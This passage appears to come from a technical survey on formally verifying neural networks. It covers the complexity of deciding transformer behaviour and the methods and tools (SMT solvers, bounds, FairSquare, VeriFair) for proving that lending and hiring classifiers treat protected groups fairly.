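Limiting the length of the text makes the problem decidable. Its complexity then depends on how the limit is written, because computer scientists measure running time against the length of the question. If a limit of one million is written as a million tally marks, the longest permitted text is about as long as the question, and the problem is NP-complete. If the same limit is written in digits, it takes only seven symbols, so the text can be exponentially longer than the question, and the problem is NEXPTIME-complete. (NEXPTIME is the exponential counterpart of NP, in which the evidence for a "yes" may be exponentially long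 and take exponential time to check.) The notation does not change the amount of work needed to check all texts of up to a million tokens.

Another way to make the problem decidable is to use fixed-width arithmetic, in which every number has the same limited number of bits, as on actual hardware. Such an encoder can distinguish only a limited number of situations. If it accepts an extremely long text, it also accepts a shorter one made by cutting out some piece, so a checker only has to search texts up to a bounded length. That length can be exponential in the size of the encoder, and the problem is NEXPTIME-hard if the designer may choose any way of encoding positions.

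### Multiplying and counting with attention

These hardness proofs rely on average-hard attention, and Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange left open whether similar results hold for softmax. *The Counting Power of Transformers* (Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues, 2025) proved that they do for texts of unlimited length. It is undecidable whether a softmax encoder accepts at least one text, even if the encoder has just two attention layers and no information about token order.

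The proof shows how attention can multiply. In a six-token text with three *a*s, two *b*s and an end marker, an attention layer that weights all positions equally can calculate the share of *a*s, which is 3/6. ReLU units then keep this number at the positions with a *b* and replace it with 0 elsewhere. Averaging again gives (2 × 3/6)/6 = 6/36, which is the product of the two counts divided by the square of the length. By repeating such steps, an encoder can evaluate any polynomial in the numbers of *a*s, *b*s and other tokens, and accept the text only if the result is zero. The encoder then accepts at least one text exactly when the polynomial equals zero for some whole numbers, and by Matiyasevich's theorem no algorithm can decide that for every polynomial.

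Softmax also gives equal weights to equal scores, so the argument doesn't require an idealised form of attention. It does require numbers with more digits as the text gets longer, though logarithmic growth is enough. To test whether such encoders are more than a theoretical construction, Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues trained softmax encoders to recognise texts in which the number of *b*s is at most the *k*th power of the number of *a*s. For *k* from 1 to 5, accuracy was about 99 per cent on texts of up to 500 letters and at least 94 per cent on texts of 501 to 1,000. Training can therefore approximate simple polynomial rules, but this is far from showing that it would ever produce the contrived encoders in the proof.

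In *Transformers Are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) study two problems for transformers with unique-hard attention. Emptiness is whether a transformer rejects every text, and equivalence is whether two transformers accept exactly the same texts. Their hardness result holds even when all numbers are integers with a fixed number of bits. Attribute independence is a special case of equivalence, because a transformer satisfies it exactly when it is equivalent to a copy that reads each group's words as the other's.

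Both problems are EXPSPACE-complete. EXPSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with memory that grows exponentially with the size of the question. Under standard assumptions, the hardest of them take doubly exponential time.

Small transformers can check very long calculations. Suppose a text lists the cells of a grid row by row, with an *N*-bit label before each cell, so that each row has 2^*N* cells. A transformer whose size grows only polynomially with *N* can check that the labels count up correctly. It can also compare each cell with the one directly above it by attending to the most recent cell with the same label. If each row represents a machine's memory at one step, the transformer can check an entire run of a machine with 2^*N* memory cells. Such a machine can count to about 2^(2^*N*), so the shortest text that the transformer accepts may be at least that long.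 For *N* = 10, that is more than 10³⁰⁸ tokens.

| Type of transformer | Length of text | Numbers | Does it accept any text? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average-hard attention | Unlimited | Exact or logarithmic precision | Undecidable | Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange |
| Average-hard attention | Limit in tally marks | Exact | NP-complete | Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange |
| Average-hard attention | Limit in digits | Exact | NEXPTIME-complete | Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange |
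| Softmax or average-hard attention, any position encoding | Unlimited | Fixed width | Decidable but NEXPTIME-hard | Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange |
| Unique-hard attention | Unlimited | Exact or fixed width | EXPSPACE-complete | Bergsträßer and colleagues |
| Softmax attention, two layers | Unlimited | Exact or logarithmic precision | Undecidable | Sälzer, Köcher and colleagues |

### Replacing the transformer with something simpler

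Some researchers try to avoid this difficulty by verifying a simpler program instead of the transformer itself. *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs* (Jiang, Hague and colleagues, 2026) uses C-RASP, a small programming language that theorists designed to express what transformers can learn. A C-RASP program counts how many tokens so far meet certain conditions and compares the counts. To recognise correctly nested brackets, for example, it checks that closing brackets never outnumber opening ones and that the totals are equal at the end.

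Jiang and colleagues translate such programs into Lustre, a language for embedded control software that already has good verification tools. These tools can prove that two programs accept the same texts, or find a text on which they differ. In one experiment, the system searched for small programs equivalent to given ones, with a time limit of 300 seconds. It succeeded on 15 of 18 simple text-recognition tasks, and verification took between 10 and 91 seconds for each.

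Equivalence of C-RASP programs is undecidable in general, so the tools must sometimes fail. No practical method translates a trained transformer into C-RASP, which is a more serious limitation for anyone who has such a model. Jiang and colleagues learn their programs directly from examples, so the proofs apply to those programs, and a transformer trained on the same examples might behave differently.

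Agarwal and colleagues approximate a single-layer transformer with a weighted automaton, a machine with finitely many states that assigns a number to each text. Their method fills in a table with a row for every possible beginning of a text and a column for every ending, up to a chosen length. With 50,000 tokens and beginnings and endings of at most two tokens, the table has about 6 × 10¹⁸ entries. They have not applied the method to real transformers, and they name the table's exponential growth with the chosen length as the main obstacle.

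### Hard in the worst case, easier in practice

Like undecidability, NP-completeness is a worst-case result. If P ≠ NP, every exact verifier is slow on some ReLU networks, but those may be very different from the networks people use. Katz and colleagues proved several properties of prototype networks for avoiding aircraft collisions. Each network had 300 ReLU units, too many to check all 2³⁰⁰ on/off patterns, but their solver could often ignore whether a unit was on or off.

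Networks that are hard to verify do not all depend on perfectly tuned weights, under a standard assumption used by Soltanalian (2026) in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*. In the paper's setting, an adversary chooses a ReLU network, and then every weight receives a random error, typically of about 0.0005. Soltanalian proves that, under this assumption, no sound and complete verifier takes polynomial time on average for every network the adversary might choose. By contrast, the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear inequalities, takes exponential time on some contrived problems but is fast on average after small random changes to the numbers in any problem.

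The proof starts from puzzles that are either solvable or so far from solvable that every attempt violates at least a tenth of the conditions. Distinguishing the two kinds is NP-hard. For a puzzle with 600 conditions, Soltanalian's network can reach an output of 200 if the puzzle is solvable and at most 180 if it isn't. The verifier has to determine whether the output can exceed 190. The random errors could change the right answer only if they shifted the output by at least 10, which has a probability below 10⁻³².

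This rules out one hopeful explanation for why verification often works, but it still assumes that the adversary chooses the initial network. Soltanalian does not claim that trained networks are usually hard to verify. A lender's network might be easy to verify because of how it was trained, and trying to verify it is the way to find out.

The hardness results also differ in what they assume. Those for ReLU networks depend on P and NP being different, which is still unproved. Soltanalian assumes that even randomized algorithms that may occasionally be wrong cannot solve every problem in NP in polynomial time. This implies that P and NP are different, so it is at least as hard to prove. The results for transformers would hold even if P = NP, because mathematicians have already proved that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve a NEXPTIME-hard or EXPSPACE-hard problem.

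All these results concern verifiers that are both sound and complete. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange point out that all the verification methods developed for transformers so far are incomplete, so the bounds don't apply to them directly.

### Language models with a fixed context window

A deployed language model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can take into account at once. If the window holds 100,000 tokens and the vocabulary contains 100,000, there are about 10⁵⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ways to fill the window. That number is finite, so every question about how the model responds is decidable in principle, but there are too many inputs to try them all.

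A model of this kind is not Turing-complete, because its memory is limited. If it always chooses the most likely next token and drops the oldest token whenever the window is full, the contents of the window must eventually repeat, and the model then produces the same text over and over. Jiang and colleagues note that transformers become Turing-complete if they can write down intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought. But that requires unlimited room for the steps. An AI agent that stores notes in external files has more memory than its window holds, and if that storage is treated as unlimited, the halting problem applies to the agent as a whole.

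The undecidability results for transformers therefore don't apply to a model limited to its context window. Agarwal and colleagues explain that theorists assume texts of unlimited length so that they can compare transformers with other models of computation. The EXPSPACE result is a poor guide to such a model too, because its proof relies on texts far longer than any window. It also concerns unique-hard attention, and Bergsträßer and colleagues leave the corresponding analysis of fixed-precision softmax transformers to future work.

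When the length limit on texts is written in tally marks, the search for a forbidden response is in NP, because a prompt that produces one is short evidence that anyone can check by running the model. The proof that this search is also NP-hard uses average-hard attention, but the 3-SAT network extends the result to softmax models, provided the context window, the model and the precision of its numbers can grow with the 3-SAT formula. In that network, an attention layer that weights all positions equally can collect a yes-or-no answer from each one, and ReLU units can then check whether the answers satisfy the formula.

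Complexity theory describes how the computation a problem needs grows with the problem's size, so it doesn't directly estimate how much a proof would need for one model with a fixed window. It does suggest that a method that works for every model will be too slow, so a feasible proof has to use something specific about the model or restrict its inputs. Agarwal and colleagues recommend restricting inputs to a known structure. In the simplest case, a lender might accept only letters that follow a template, with three fields that each have ten possible values and a fourth that names one of two groups. If the model is deterministic, running it on all 2,000 possible letters proves or refutes attribute independence for the letters the lender accepts.

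## Proving that a protected attribute never changes a decision

A proof of attribute independence has to show that any two applicants who differ only in the protected attribute get the same decision. Solvers can sometimes prove this even when a classifier has too many possible inputs to test one by one.

### Two copies of one classifier

Most neural network verifiers check properties of individual runs, such as that no permitted input produces a forbidden output. Proving that a protected attribute never changes a decision involves comparing two runs, so *CertiFair* (Khedr and Shoukry, 2022) places two copies of the network side by side and treats them as one network. This combined network takes both applicants' features as a single input, and each copy computes its own decision, 0 or 1. A final layer computes the absolute difference between the decisions, which ReLU units can do because |*a*|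 = ReLU(*a*) + ReLU(−*a*). The verifier then checks that this difference is never 1 when the two applicants differ only in the protected attribute.

Here is a network small enough to verify by hand. An applicant has an income *x*, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and a group *g*, which is 0 or 1. The network computes

score = ReLU(2*x* − 1) + 0.1*g*

and approves the applicant if the score is at least 0.5. Both copies receive the same *x*, but one has *g* = 0 and the other *g* = 1. A counterexample is an income at which exactly one of the two scores reaches 0.5.

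### Solving the constraints

An SMT solver (the letters stand for "satisfiability modulo theories") determines whether a list of conditions that mixes logic with arithmetic can all be true at once. For the small network, the conditions are that *x* lies between 0 and 1, that each copy computes its score correctly, and that one score is at least 0.5 while the other is below it. The solver can consider the two states of the ReLU unit separately:

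1. If the unit is off, it outputs 0, so the scores are 0 and 0.1. Neither reaches 0.5, which contradicts the last condition.
2. If the unit is on, the scores are 2*x* − 1 and 2*x* − 0.9. The second reaches 0.5 when *x* is at least 0.7, and the first when *x* is at least 0.75. The decisions differ for incomes from 0.7 up to, but not including, 0.75.

The solver then returns one such income, for example *x* = 0.72, where the scores are 0.44 and 0.54. If the lender deleted the term 0.1*g*, both cases would end in a contradiction, which would prove attribute independence.

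A larger network has many more combinations of states. Solvers skip most of them by learning from contradictions. For example, if the states of three units conflict, the solver rules out every combination that contains those three states. But the problem is NP-complete, so a solver may run out of time and return "unknown".

*Uncovering Discrimination Clusters* (Akash, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) uses a different kind of solver, for mixed-integer linear programs. These programs maximise a quantity subject to linear constraints, and some variables must be whole numbers. The encoding splits each unit's sum into a positive part and a negative part, and a variable that must be 0 or 1 forces one part to be zero. At *x* = 0.3, for example, the sum 2*x* − 1 is −0.4, so the positive part is 0 and the negative part is 0.4. The solver maximises the difference between the two copies' scores, and the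 network passes if the maximum is at most 0.05.

That criterion differs slightly from attribute independence. The small network fails it at every income because the scores always differ by 0.1, although the decisions differ for only 5 per cent of incomes. If the bonus for *g* = 1 were 0.04, the network would pass, but an income of 0.74 would still lead to different decisions, because the score would be 0.48 for *g* = 0 and 0.52 for *g* = 1.

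### Bounds and splitting

Another method needs less computation because it passes ranges of inputs through the network. If *x* lies between 0 and 1, then 2*x* − 1 lies between −1 and 1, and the ReLU unit outputs a value between 0 and 1. The score is between 0 and 1 for group 0, and between 0.1 and 1.1 for group 1. Both ranges contain the threshold of 0.5, so they don't show whether changing the group can change a decision.

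The remedy is to split the range of incomes and try again on each part. Five splits, each halving an undecided part, give the following result. Each part includes its lower end but not its upper end, except the last, which also includes 1.

| Income | Score, group 0 | Score, group 1 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 0 | 0.1 | Proved: both rejected |
| 0.5 to 0.625 | 0 to 0.25 | 0.1 to 0.35 | Proved: both rejected |
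| 0.625 to 0.6875 | 0.25 to 0.375 | 0.35 to 0.475 | Proved: both rejected |
| 0.6875 to 0.71875 | 0.375 to 0.4375 | 0.475 to 0.5375 | Undecided |
| 0.71875 to 0.75 | 0.4375 to 0.5 | 0.5375 to 0.6 | Refuted: only group 1 approved |
| 0.75 to 1 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.6 to 1.1 | Proved: both approved |

This proves equal treatment for 93.75 per cent of the range and refutes it for about 3 per cent. Further splits bring these figures arbitrarily close to the true ones, 95 and 5 per cent. But repeated halving never cuts exactly at 0.7, so some part of the range around that income always stays undecided. Tools that work this way therefore stop at a fixed depth.

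In larger networks, the bounds are also loose because interval arithmetic ignores how units that share inputs depend on each other. Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, give an example with two inputs, *x*₁ from 0 to 8 and *x*₂ from −1 to 1. One unit computes ReLU(*x*₁ + 6*x*₂), another computes ReLU(*x*₁ − 6*x*₂), and the output is 1 minus a tenth of their sum. Each unit can reach 14, so interval arithmetic gives −1.8 as the lowest possible output. But the first unit reaches 14 only when *x*₂ is 1, and the second only when *x*₂ is −1, so the true minimum is −0.6. Symbolic bounds reduce the error by recording each unit's limits as formulas in the inputs, which preserves some of the dependence between units.

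*FairQuant* (Kim, Wang and Wang, 2024) combines symbolic bounds with splitting. Its example is a hiring network whose inputs are an interview score from 1 to 5, years of experience from 0 to 5, and gender, which gives 30 pairs of applicants who differ only in gender. The first attempt is undecided. The tool then estimates how strongly each feature can move the output by multiplying the feature's range by a bound on its effect per unit. The estimate is 2.4 for the interview score and 1.2 for experience, so the tool splits the interview score. For scores of 4 and 5, the bounds show that the network accepts both applicants in every pair, which settles 12 of the 30 pairs. A further split settles the six pairs with a score of 3. The remaining pairs include a counterexample in which the network accepts a woman and rejects a man, both with an interview score of 1 and three years of experience.

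### What the tools have proved about neural networks

Libra (2020) was an early attempt to certify networks of this kind. According to Kim and colleagues, it needs several hours for a network with 20 hidden units, even on several processors. Fairify (2023) divides the inputs into parts in advance and gives each part to an SMT solver. Kim and colleagues compared it with FairQuant on 32 networks, with a limit of 30 minutes per network and, for Fairify, 100 seconds per part. The networks used four standard datasets: Bank (who will subscribe to a bank's product), German (credit risk), Adult (who earns more than $50,000) and COMPAS (who will reoffend).

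| Dataset and protected attribute | Networks | Hidden units | Proved by Fairify | Proved by FairQuant | Refuted by FairQuant | Undecided by FairQuant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank, age | 8 | 18 to 300 | 1–77% | 84–96% | 0% | 4–16% |
| German, age | 5 | 9 to 124 | 0–99% | 33–99.8% | 0% | 0.2–67% |
| Adult, gender | 12 | 10 to 200 | 0–0.6% | 19–91% | 0% | 9–81% |
| COMPAS, race | 7 | 24 to 10,000 | 0–80% | 97–98% | 2–3% | 0% |

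FairQuant found counterexamples in all 32 networks, so none of them satisfies attribute independence. The zeros under "refuted" are consistent with this, because FairQuant counts a part as refuted only if every pair in it gets different decisions. Once it has split a part often enough and finds a single counterexample there, it stops splitting and leaves the part undecided. Fairify found counterexamples in only 20 networks. This comparison may somewhat understate what Fairify can do, since the machine had only 4 gigabytes of memory and Fairify ran out on the two largest networks.

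The number of features seems to affect the difficulty of a proof more than the number of units does. FairQuant settled every input of the COMPAS network, which has 10,000 units but only six features, in under two minutes. On an Adult network with 200 units and 13 features, it took eight minutes and left three-quarters of the inputs undecided.

For the same reason, a verifier's success on large networks is weak evidence that it can prove fairness. Many of the problems in VNN-COMP, the annual International Verification of Neural Networks Competition for general-purpose verifiers, concern robustness, which means that small changes to one given input, such as a photograph, do not change the output. The verifier has to cover only a small neighbourhood of that input, whereas a proof of attribute independence has to cover every possible applicant. When Kim and colleagues tried α-β-CROWN, a leading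 robustness verifier, on the two-copy network, it found counterexamples within seconds but then stopped without determining how much of the input domain was fair.

These percentages are shares of all the forms an applicant could fill in, weighted equally, not shares of the people who apply. The two can differ widely. Ma and colleagues found that changing a person's age could change a COMPAS network's decision for 11 per cent of randomly generated inputs but for 45 per cent of the people in the dataset. For a Bank network, the figures were 7 per cent and 1 per cent. A certificate that covers 90 per cent of possible inputs might therefore cover nearly all of a lender's applicants or far fewer than 90 per cent of them.

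A counterexample also doesn't show how badly a network treats someone. Akash and colleagues divide scores into bands 0.05 wide and count how many bands one person could fall into if only their protected attributes changed. They studied 20 networks with 10 to 318 units, trained on the Adult and Bank data. In ten of the 12 Adult networks, they found people who could fall into 15 or more of the 20 bands, averaged over repeated runs. These figures are lower bounds, because the random search may miss worse cases. Proving that nobody can fall into more than *k* bands would require *k* + 1 copies of the network.

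Akash and colleagues' study also shows why failing to find a violation shouldn't be reported as a proof of fairness. They say they certified two of the Bank networks as fair, but their own results list counterexamples that Fairify found in both. The certificates and the counterexamples can't both be right. The solver had a limit of 100 seconds, so it may have run out of time before finding a violation.

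### Exact answers for tree ensembles

Lenders and insurers often prefer classifiers built from decision trees for data in tables. A decision tree applies a series of tests, such as whether income is below 300, and outputs a number. A tree ensemble adds up the numbers from many trees and compares the total with a threshold.

Each combination of paths through the trees corresponds to a box of inputs, defined by a range for each feature, and everyone in the box gets the same score. *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (Zhao, Toda and Kitamura, 2025) uses this to calculate exactly what share of inputs a protected attribute can affect. An SMT solver lists the pairs of boxes that get different decisions and contain people who differ only in the protected attribute. The tool then finds where each pair overlaps on the other features and measures the combined size of these regions.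 If it has to stop early, it still gives guaranteed upper and lower limits on the share.

The experiments used ensembles of 50 decision trees, each at most three questions deep, with a limit of 600 seconds per calculation. The law school dataset records whether students pass the bar examination.

| Dataset | Protected attribute | Inputs treated fairly | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Race | 100% | under 0.1 |
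| Adult | Gender | 100% | under 0.1 |
| Adult | Age | 99.64% | 26 |
| Bank | Age | 91.83% | 102 |
| COMPAS | Race | 97.15% | 34 |
| COMPAS | Gender | 98.54% | 34 |
| German | Age | 99.96% | 27 |
| German | Gender | 97.81% | 31 |
| Law school | Race | 99.91% | 226 |
| Law school | Gender | 100% | under 0.1 |

In three of the ten cases, this is a complete proof of attribute independence. These proofs took very little time, probably because the trained trees never test race or gender. If so, they are structural proofs like the one for the first lending program. In the other seven cases, the remaining share is refuted and nothing is undecided.

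The right places to cut are the thresholds in the trees. Zhao and colleagues also tried a general splitting method like FairQuant's on the same ten problems. It finished nine when it cut at those thresholds but only five when it halved ranges, for much the same reason that halving never reaches 0.7 in the small network.

Exact calculation also finds violations that testing misses. For race in the law school data, two of the four testing tools found no violations in an hour, although 0.09 per cent of inputs are affected. The main limitation is model size, because the number of boxes typically grows exponentially with the number of trees.

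### Training and repairing networks so that a proof exists

If a network fails, its developers can change it until it passes. Khedr and Shoukry do this during training by adding a penalty based on an upper bound on the difference between the two copies' scores. They then divide the inputs into parts, one for each combination of categorical features such as occupation, and count the parts for which the verifier proves there is no counterexample. Most of their networks had two hidden layers of 20 units.

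| Dataset | Parts proved, ordinary training | Parts proved, with penalty | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 2% | 98% | 84.6% | 82.3% |
| German | 15% | 93% | 75.3% | 72.7% |
| COMPAS | 47% | 100% | 68.3% | 65.1% |
| Law school | 34% | 70% | 87.6% | 84.9% |

The COMPAS network has a complete proof, but it lost about three percentage points of accuracy. A network that gave everybody the same answer would also satisfy the property, so Khedr and Shoukry report the share of positive decisions too. For COMPAS, that share rose from 62 to 66 per cent, which suggests that the network still distinguishes between people.

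Ma and colleagues repair networks that are already trained. They choose 100 people from the training data and group each one with everyone who differs from that person only in the protected attribute. Their tool first adjusts the earlier layers to narrow the bounds on the last layer's inputs. It then solves a mixed-integer program to find the smallest change to the last layer that gives everyone in the same group the same decision.

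In the two-input example, the protected attribute is *x*₁, and the network says "yes" when the output is at least 0. The output can fall to −0.6, so some people get a different answer because of *x*₁. Plain intervals give an upper bound of 28 on the sum of the two units, so the repair must shrink their weights from −0.1 to about −0.036 to keep the output from going negative. Symbolic bounds lower this limit to 19.6. Because the bound is tighter, the repair can keep more of the original network intact, shrinking the weights only to about −0.051.

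On nine combinations of dataset and attribute, the repair removed every violation for the 100 chosen people. It took 18 seconds on average and reduced accuracy by 2.3 percentage points. The proof covers only those people and their counterparts. Ma and colleagues estimate from 100,000 random inputs that the repair also removed 93 per cent of the unfairness across the whole input domain. In the Adult data, changing race still altered the decision for 1.5 per cent of people, down from 4.2 per cent before the repair, so the repaired network does not satisfy attribute independence.

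That gap between checking chosen people and checking all possible people is general. Khedr and Shoukry ran both checks on a network trained on the Adult data, treating people as similar if their numerical features were close. With one of the tolerances they tried, the verifier found no violations around any person in the training data, but in the check of all possible people it could certify only 57 per cent of the parts of the input space.

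### When another feature reveals the group

A lender can ensure attribute independence without any of these tools by deleting the protected attribute from the form, but may still discriminate if other features reveal the group. Suppose that 90 per cent of group A live in the north of a city and 90 per cent of group B in the south, and that a program approves exactly the applicants from the north. Changing only an applicant's group never changes the decision, so a proof of independence would be valid. Yet the program approves 90 per cent of one group and 10 per cent of the other, and few people would call this fair if location has nothing to do with repayment. Khedr and Shoukry make the same objection to dropping the attribute, and cite discrimination in housing, criminal justice and education by systems that never use it.

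*Provable Fairness for Neural Network Models using Formal Verification* (Borca-Tasciuc, Guo and colleagues, 2022) measures the two problems separately. The first measure is the probability that a person's decision would change if only their group changed, which is zero for the postcode program. The second applies one group's acceptance rule to both populations and compares the share of each that it accepts, which gives a difference of 80 percentage points for the same program. In the paper's experiments, randomly shuffling the protected attribute in the training data reduced the first measure much more than the second. A training method can therefore remove a network's direct use of race and leave most of its reliance on proxies in place. The second measure requires a population model, and calculating it exactly becomes infeasible with more than a few continuous features.

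The regulator can respond by changing which pairs of applicants count as similar. Vidal and Ferry (2026) note in their survey of the method, *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, that the two-copy search works for any similarity condition the solver can express. To cover postcode, the regulator drops the requirement that the two applicants share one. The solver then finds an applicant from group A in the north and one from group B in the south with equal incomes and different decisions. A program that passes this stricter test must ignore postcode as well as group. This assumes that postcode is never a legitimate reason for a decision, which may be wrong for a mortgage on a house in a flood plain. The test also covers only the proxies that somebody has listed.

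Tolerances on numerical features bring back a problem with individual fairness. A program that must give the same decision to any two people whose incomes differ by at most 0.01 can't use income to decide. Khedr and Shoukry certified every part of an Adult network under tolerances of this kind. If its numerical features can take any value in their ranges, that network must decide from categorical features alone. Zhao and colleagues avoid this by counting a pair only if the classifier is confident enough about one of the two decisions, for example more than 70 per cent confident. A classifier can then use numerical features and still meet the condition, but the condition exempts borderline applicants, whose decisions a protected attribute can most easily change.

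The other reply is to use a causal model. In the earlier example, employers pay members of group B 10 less than they would pay the same people in group A. The solver therefore compares two copies of an applicant whose income is 10 higher in group A than in group B, instead of two copies with equal incomes. The first lending program then has a counterexample, an applicant whose income is 35 in group B and 45 in group A.

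A program with thresholds of 40 for group A and 30 for group B has no counterexample under this model, but it violates ordinary attribute independence at every income from 30 to 39. The two properties are different, and a lender may be unable to prove both. The causal proof depends on the assumed size of the pay gap. If the gap is actually 5, someone in group B who earns 32 would have earned 37 in group A. The program approves that person at 32 in group B but would reject them at 37 in group A.

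Some auditors avoid specifying causes by matching the two populations statistically. Vidal and Ferry describe a 2020 method that pairs each person with a counterpart in the other group, minimizing the total difference between counterparts, and then lists the people whose decision differs from their counterpart's. This method requires a population model and a measure of distance instead of a causal model.

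## Proving that groups are treated equally on average

A single pair of applicants can refute attribute independence but not group parity. If a lending program rejects a woman and approves a man with the same income, the approval rates for women and men may still be equal, because the program may do the reverse to another pair. A verifier therefore has to measure what share of each group gets each decision, which requires a population model.

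### Counting instead of searching

Suppose that every way of filling in the form with *n* yes-or-no questions is equally common. Whether the program approves any form is a question in NP, because one approved form proves that it does. Counting the approved forms is a problem in #P (pronounced "sharp P"), the class of problems that involve counting the pieces of evidence for a "yes" to some question in NP. A problem is #P-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in #P. Such an algorithm would also give one for every problem in NP, because a count of the solutions shows whether there are any.

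Computing the exact difference between two groups' approval rates can be as hard as counting the solutions of a 3-SAT puzzle, which is #P-hard. The network that encodes such a puzzle rejects everyone in group 0 and approves the members of group 1 whose answers solve it. The difference between the two approval rates is therefore the number of solutions divided by 2ⁿ.

Computing a program's approval rate can be hard even when finding one applicant it would approve is easy. Suppose applicants are spread evenly over the possible inputs, and the program approves exactly those who satisfy a list of linear inequalities. An algorithm can find such an applicant in polynomial time. But the approval rate is the volume of the region the inequalities describe, and computing that volume is #P-hard, as Albarghouthi and colleagues note.

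Combinations of protected attributes require a search as well as a count. To find the combination of race, sex and age with the highest approval rate, a verifier has to compute the rate for each combination and compare them. Ghosh, Basu and Meel (2020), in *Justicia*, express this as a logic problem that is NP^PP-hard. Roughly, this means it is at least as hard as any search in which checking one candidate requires comparing a count with a threshold.

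These results concern exact rates. If *n* is 60 and the puzzle has one solution, the network violates attribute independence, but the approval rates differ by only about 10⁻¹⁸. Most parity criteria allow some tolerance, so tight bounds on the rates are enough to check them unless the true value is very close to the limit.

### Closing in with boxes

*Quantifying Program Bias* (Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2017) introduced FairSquare, a tool that computes such bounds. The user writes the population model as a second program, which draws a random applicant. In one example, the applicant's college rank (lower is better) comes from a normal distribution with mean 25 and standard deviation 10, and years of experience from one with mean 10 and standard deviation 5. If the applicant belongs to an ethnic minority, the model then adds 5 to their college rank. The hiring program, which never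 reads ethnicity, accepts anyone with a college rank of 5 or better, and anyone whose years of experience minus college rank is more than −5.

Each random draw is one dimension of a space, so an applicant is a point and the people hired from one group fill a region. The hiring rate depends on the volume of that region, weighted by how common each point is. This weighted volume is hard to compute for the awkward shapes these regions usually have, but easy to compute for a box. Because the model makes its draws independently, the chance that an applicant falls inside a box is the product of the chances for each dimension.

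Suppose a lender approves everyone whose income exceeds their debt, and that both are spread evenly and independently from 0 to 100. The approved region is a triangle covering half of a square. A box with incomes from 50 to 100 and debts from 0 to 50 lies inside the triangle and covers a quarter of the square. Two smaller boxes in the remaining gaps raise the total to 37.5 per cent, and four more raise it to 43.75 per cent. Each total is a lower bound on the approval rate, and boxes in the rejected half give an upper bound in the same way. After ten rounds and 1,023 boxes on each side, the approval rate must lie between 49.95 and 50.05 per cent.

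FairSquare uses an SMT solver to find the boxes and stops as soon as the bounds show whether the program meets the requirement. In the hiring example, the true rates are about 9 per cent for the minority and 19 per cent for everyone else, and FairSquare proved that their ratio is below the required 0.9. Albarghouthi and colleagues then changed the program to give each year of experience five times as much weight. This raised the rates to about 82 and 87 per cent, and FairSquare proved that the ratio exceeds 0.9. The boxes are also a certificate, because an outsider can check that each lies in the right region and add up their probabilities.

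The benchmark paired each of 13 small classifiers, which predict whether someone has a high income, with each of three population models. A combination counted as fair if the classifier predicted a high income for women at more than 85 per cent of the rate for men. With a limit of 15 minutes per stage, FairSquare proved 21 of the 39 combinations fair and 11 unfair. It failed on the other seven, including every combination that used a neural network with only three inputs and two hidden units. The method also can't handle programs with unbounded loops.

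One of the decision trees failed under both of the more realistic population models. The researchers changed it so that a low-salary decision for a woman had a 15 per cent chance of being reversed. The changed tree passed under all three models, but its accuracy fell from 79 to 76 per cent. Like separate thresholds, this repair violates attribute independence.

### Estimating the rates from samples

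A verifier can also draw random applicants from the population model, run the program on each, and count the approvals. Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of applicants it needs. If it draws *n* applicants independently, the chance that the observed approval rate differs from the true one by more than *ε* is at most

2*e*^(−2*nε*²).

To estimate one rate to within 0.01 with 99 per cent confidence, this chance must be at most 0.01:

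1. With *ε* = 0.01, the condition is 2*e*^(−0.0002*n*) ≤ 0.01.
2. Dividing by 2 and taking logarithms gives 0.0002*n* ≥ ln 200, which is about 5.2983.
3. So *n* must be at least 26,491.6, which means 26,492 applicants.

To compare two groups, the verifier must estimate both approval rates. If it allows a 0.5 per cent chance that each estimate is off by more than one percentage point, it needs 29,958 applicants per group. Suppose it then observes approval rates of 60 per cent in group A and 50 per cent in group B. With 99 per cent confidence, the true ratio is between 0.49/0.61 and 0.51/0.59, or about 0.80 and 0.86, so the program just passes the four-fifths rule.

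The number of applicants needed doesn't depend on the size of the program or of the population. Reducing the chance of error from 1 per cent to one in ten billion takes only about 4.5 times as many applicants, but halving the margin of error takes four times as many.

A verifier can't know in advance how much precision it needs, because that depends on how close the program is to the limit. But if it checks the result after every applicant and stops when the answer looks clear, each check adds another chance of a wrong answer. In *Probabilistic Verification of Fairness Properties via Concentration*, Bastani, Zhang and Solar-Lezama (2019) solve this with an inequality that remains valid no matter when the verifier stops. The inequality gives a wider margin for the same number of applicants, so by their formula a margin of 0.01 with 99 per cent confidence takes about 72,000 applicants instead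 of 26,492.

The tool VeriFair settled all 39 FairSquare problems in under 200 seconds each, with at most a one-in-ten-billion chance of error per problem. FairSquare ran out of time on four of them. FairSquare was faster on some of the simplest problems, taking 4 seconds for one decision tree on which VeriFair took two minutes. Compiling that tree reduced VeriFair's time to 0.4 seconds.

VeriFair needs only black-box access, so it can also test much larger models. Bastani and colleagues applied it to a network that recognises sketches of dogs, using a second network as the population model to generate the sketches. The two networks together have about 16 million parameters. The specification required the recogniser to identify dogs drawn outside the United States at least 85 per cent as often as dogs drawn by Americans. VeriFair finished in about ten minutes, using 28,000 sketches. Further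 runs with other limits showed that the true ratio is about 0.59, far below the required 0.85.

In those runs, sampling also became very slow near the limit. With a required ratio of 0.60, the tool took 84 hours, and at 0.59 it had still not finished after 96 hours. FairSquare has the same difficulty near the limit because its bounds have to become extremely tight.

VeriFair gives a statistical guarantee rather than a proof. FairSquare's boxes prove that its answer is correct for the given program and population model. VeriFair could be wrong even if its code and the population model are perfect, because it might happen to draw an unrepresentative set of applicants. The stated probability describes how often the method errs, not how likely this particular program is to be unfair, since the program either is unfair or isn't. The samples also can't serve as a certificate, because an auditor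 who distrusts them has to draw new ones.

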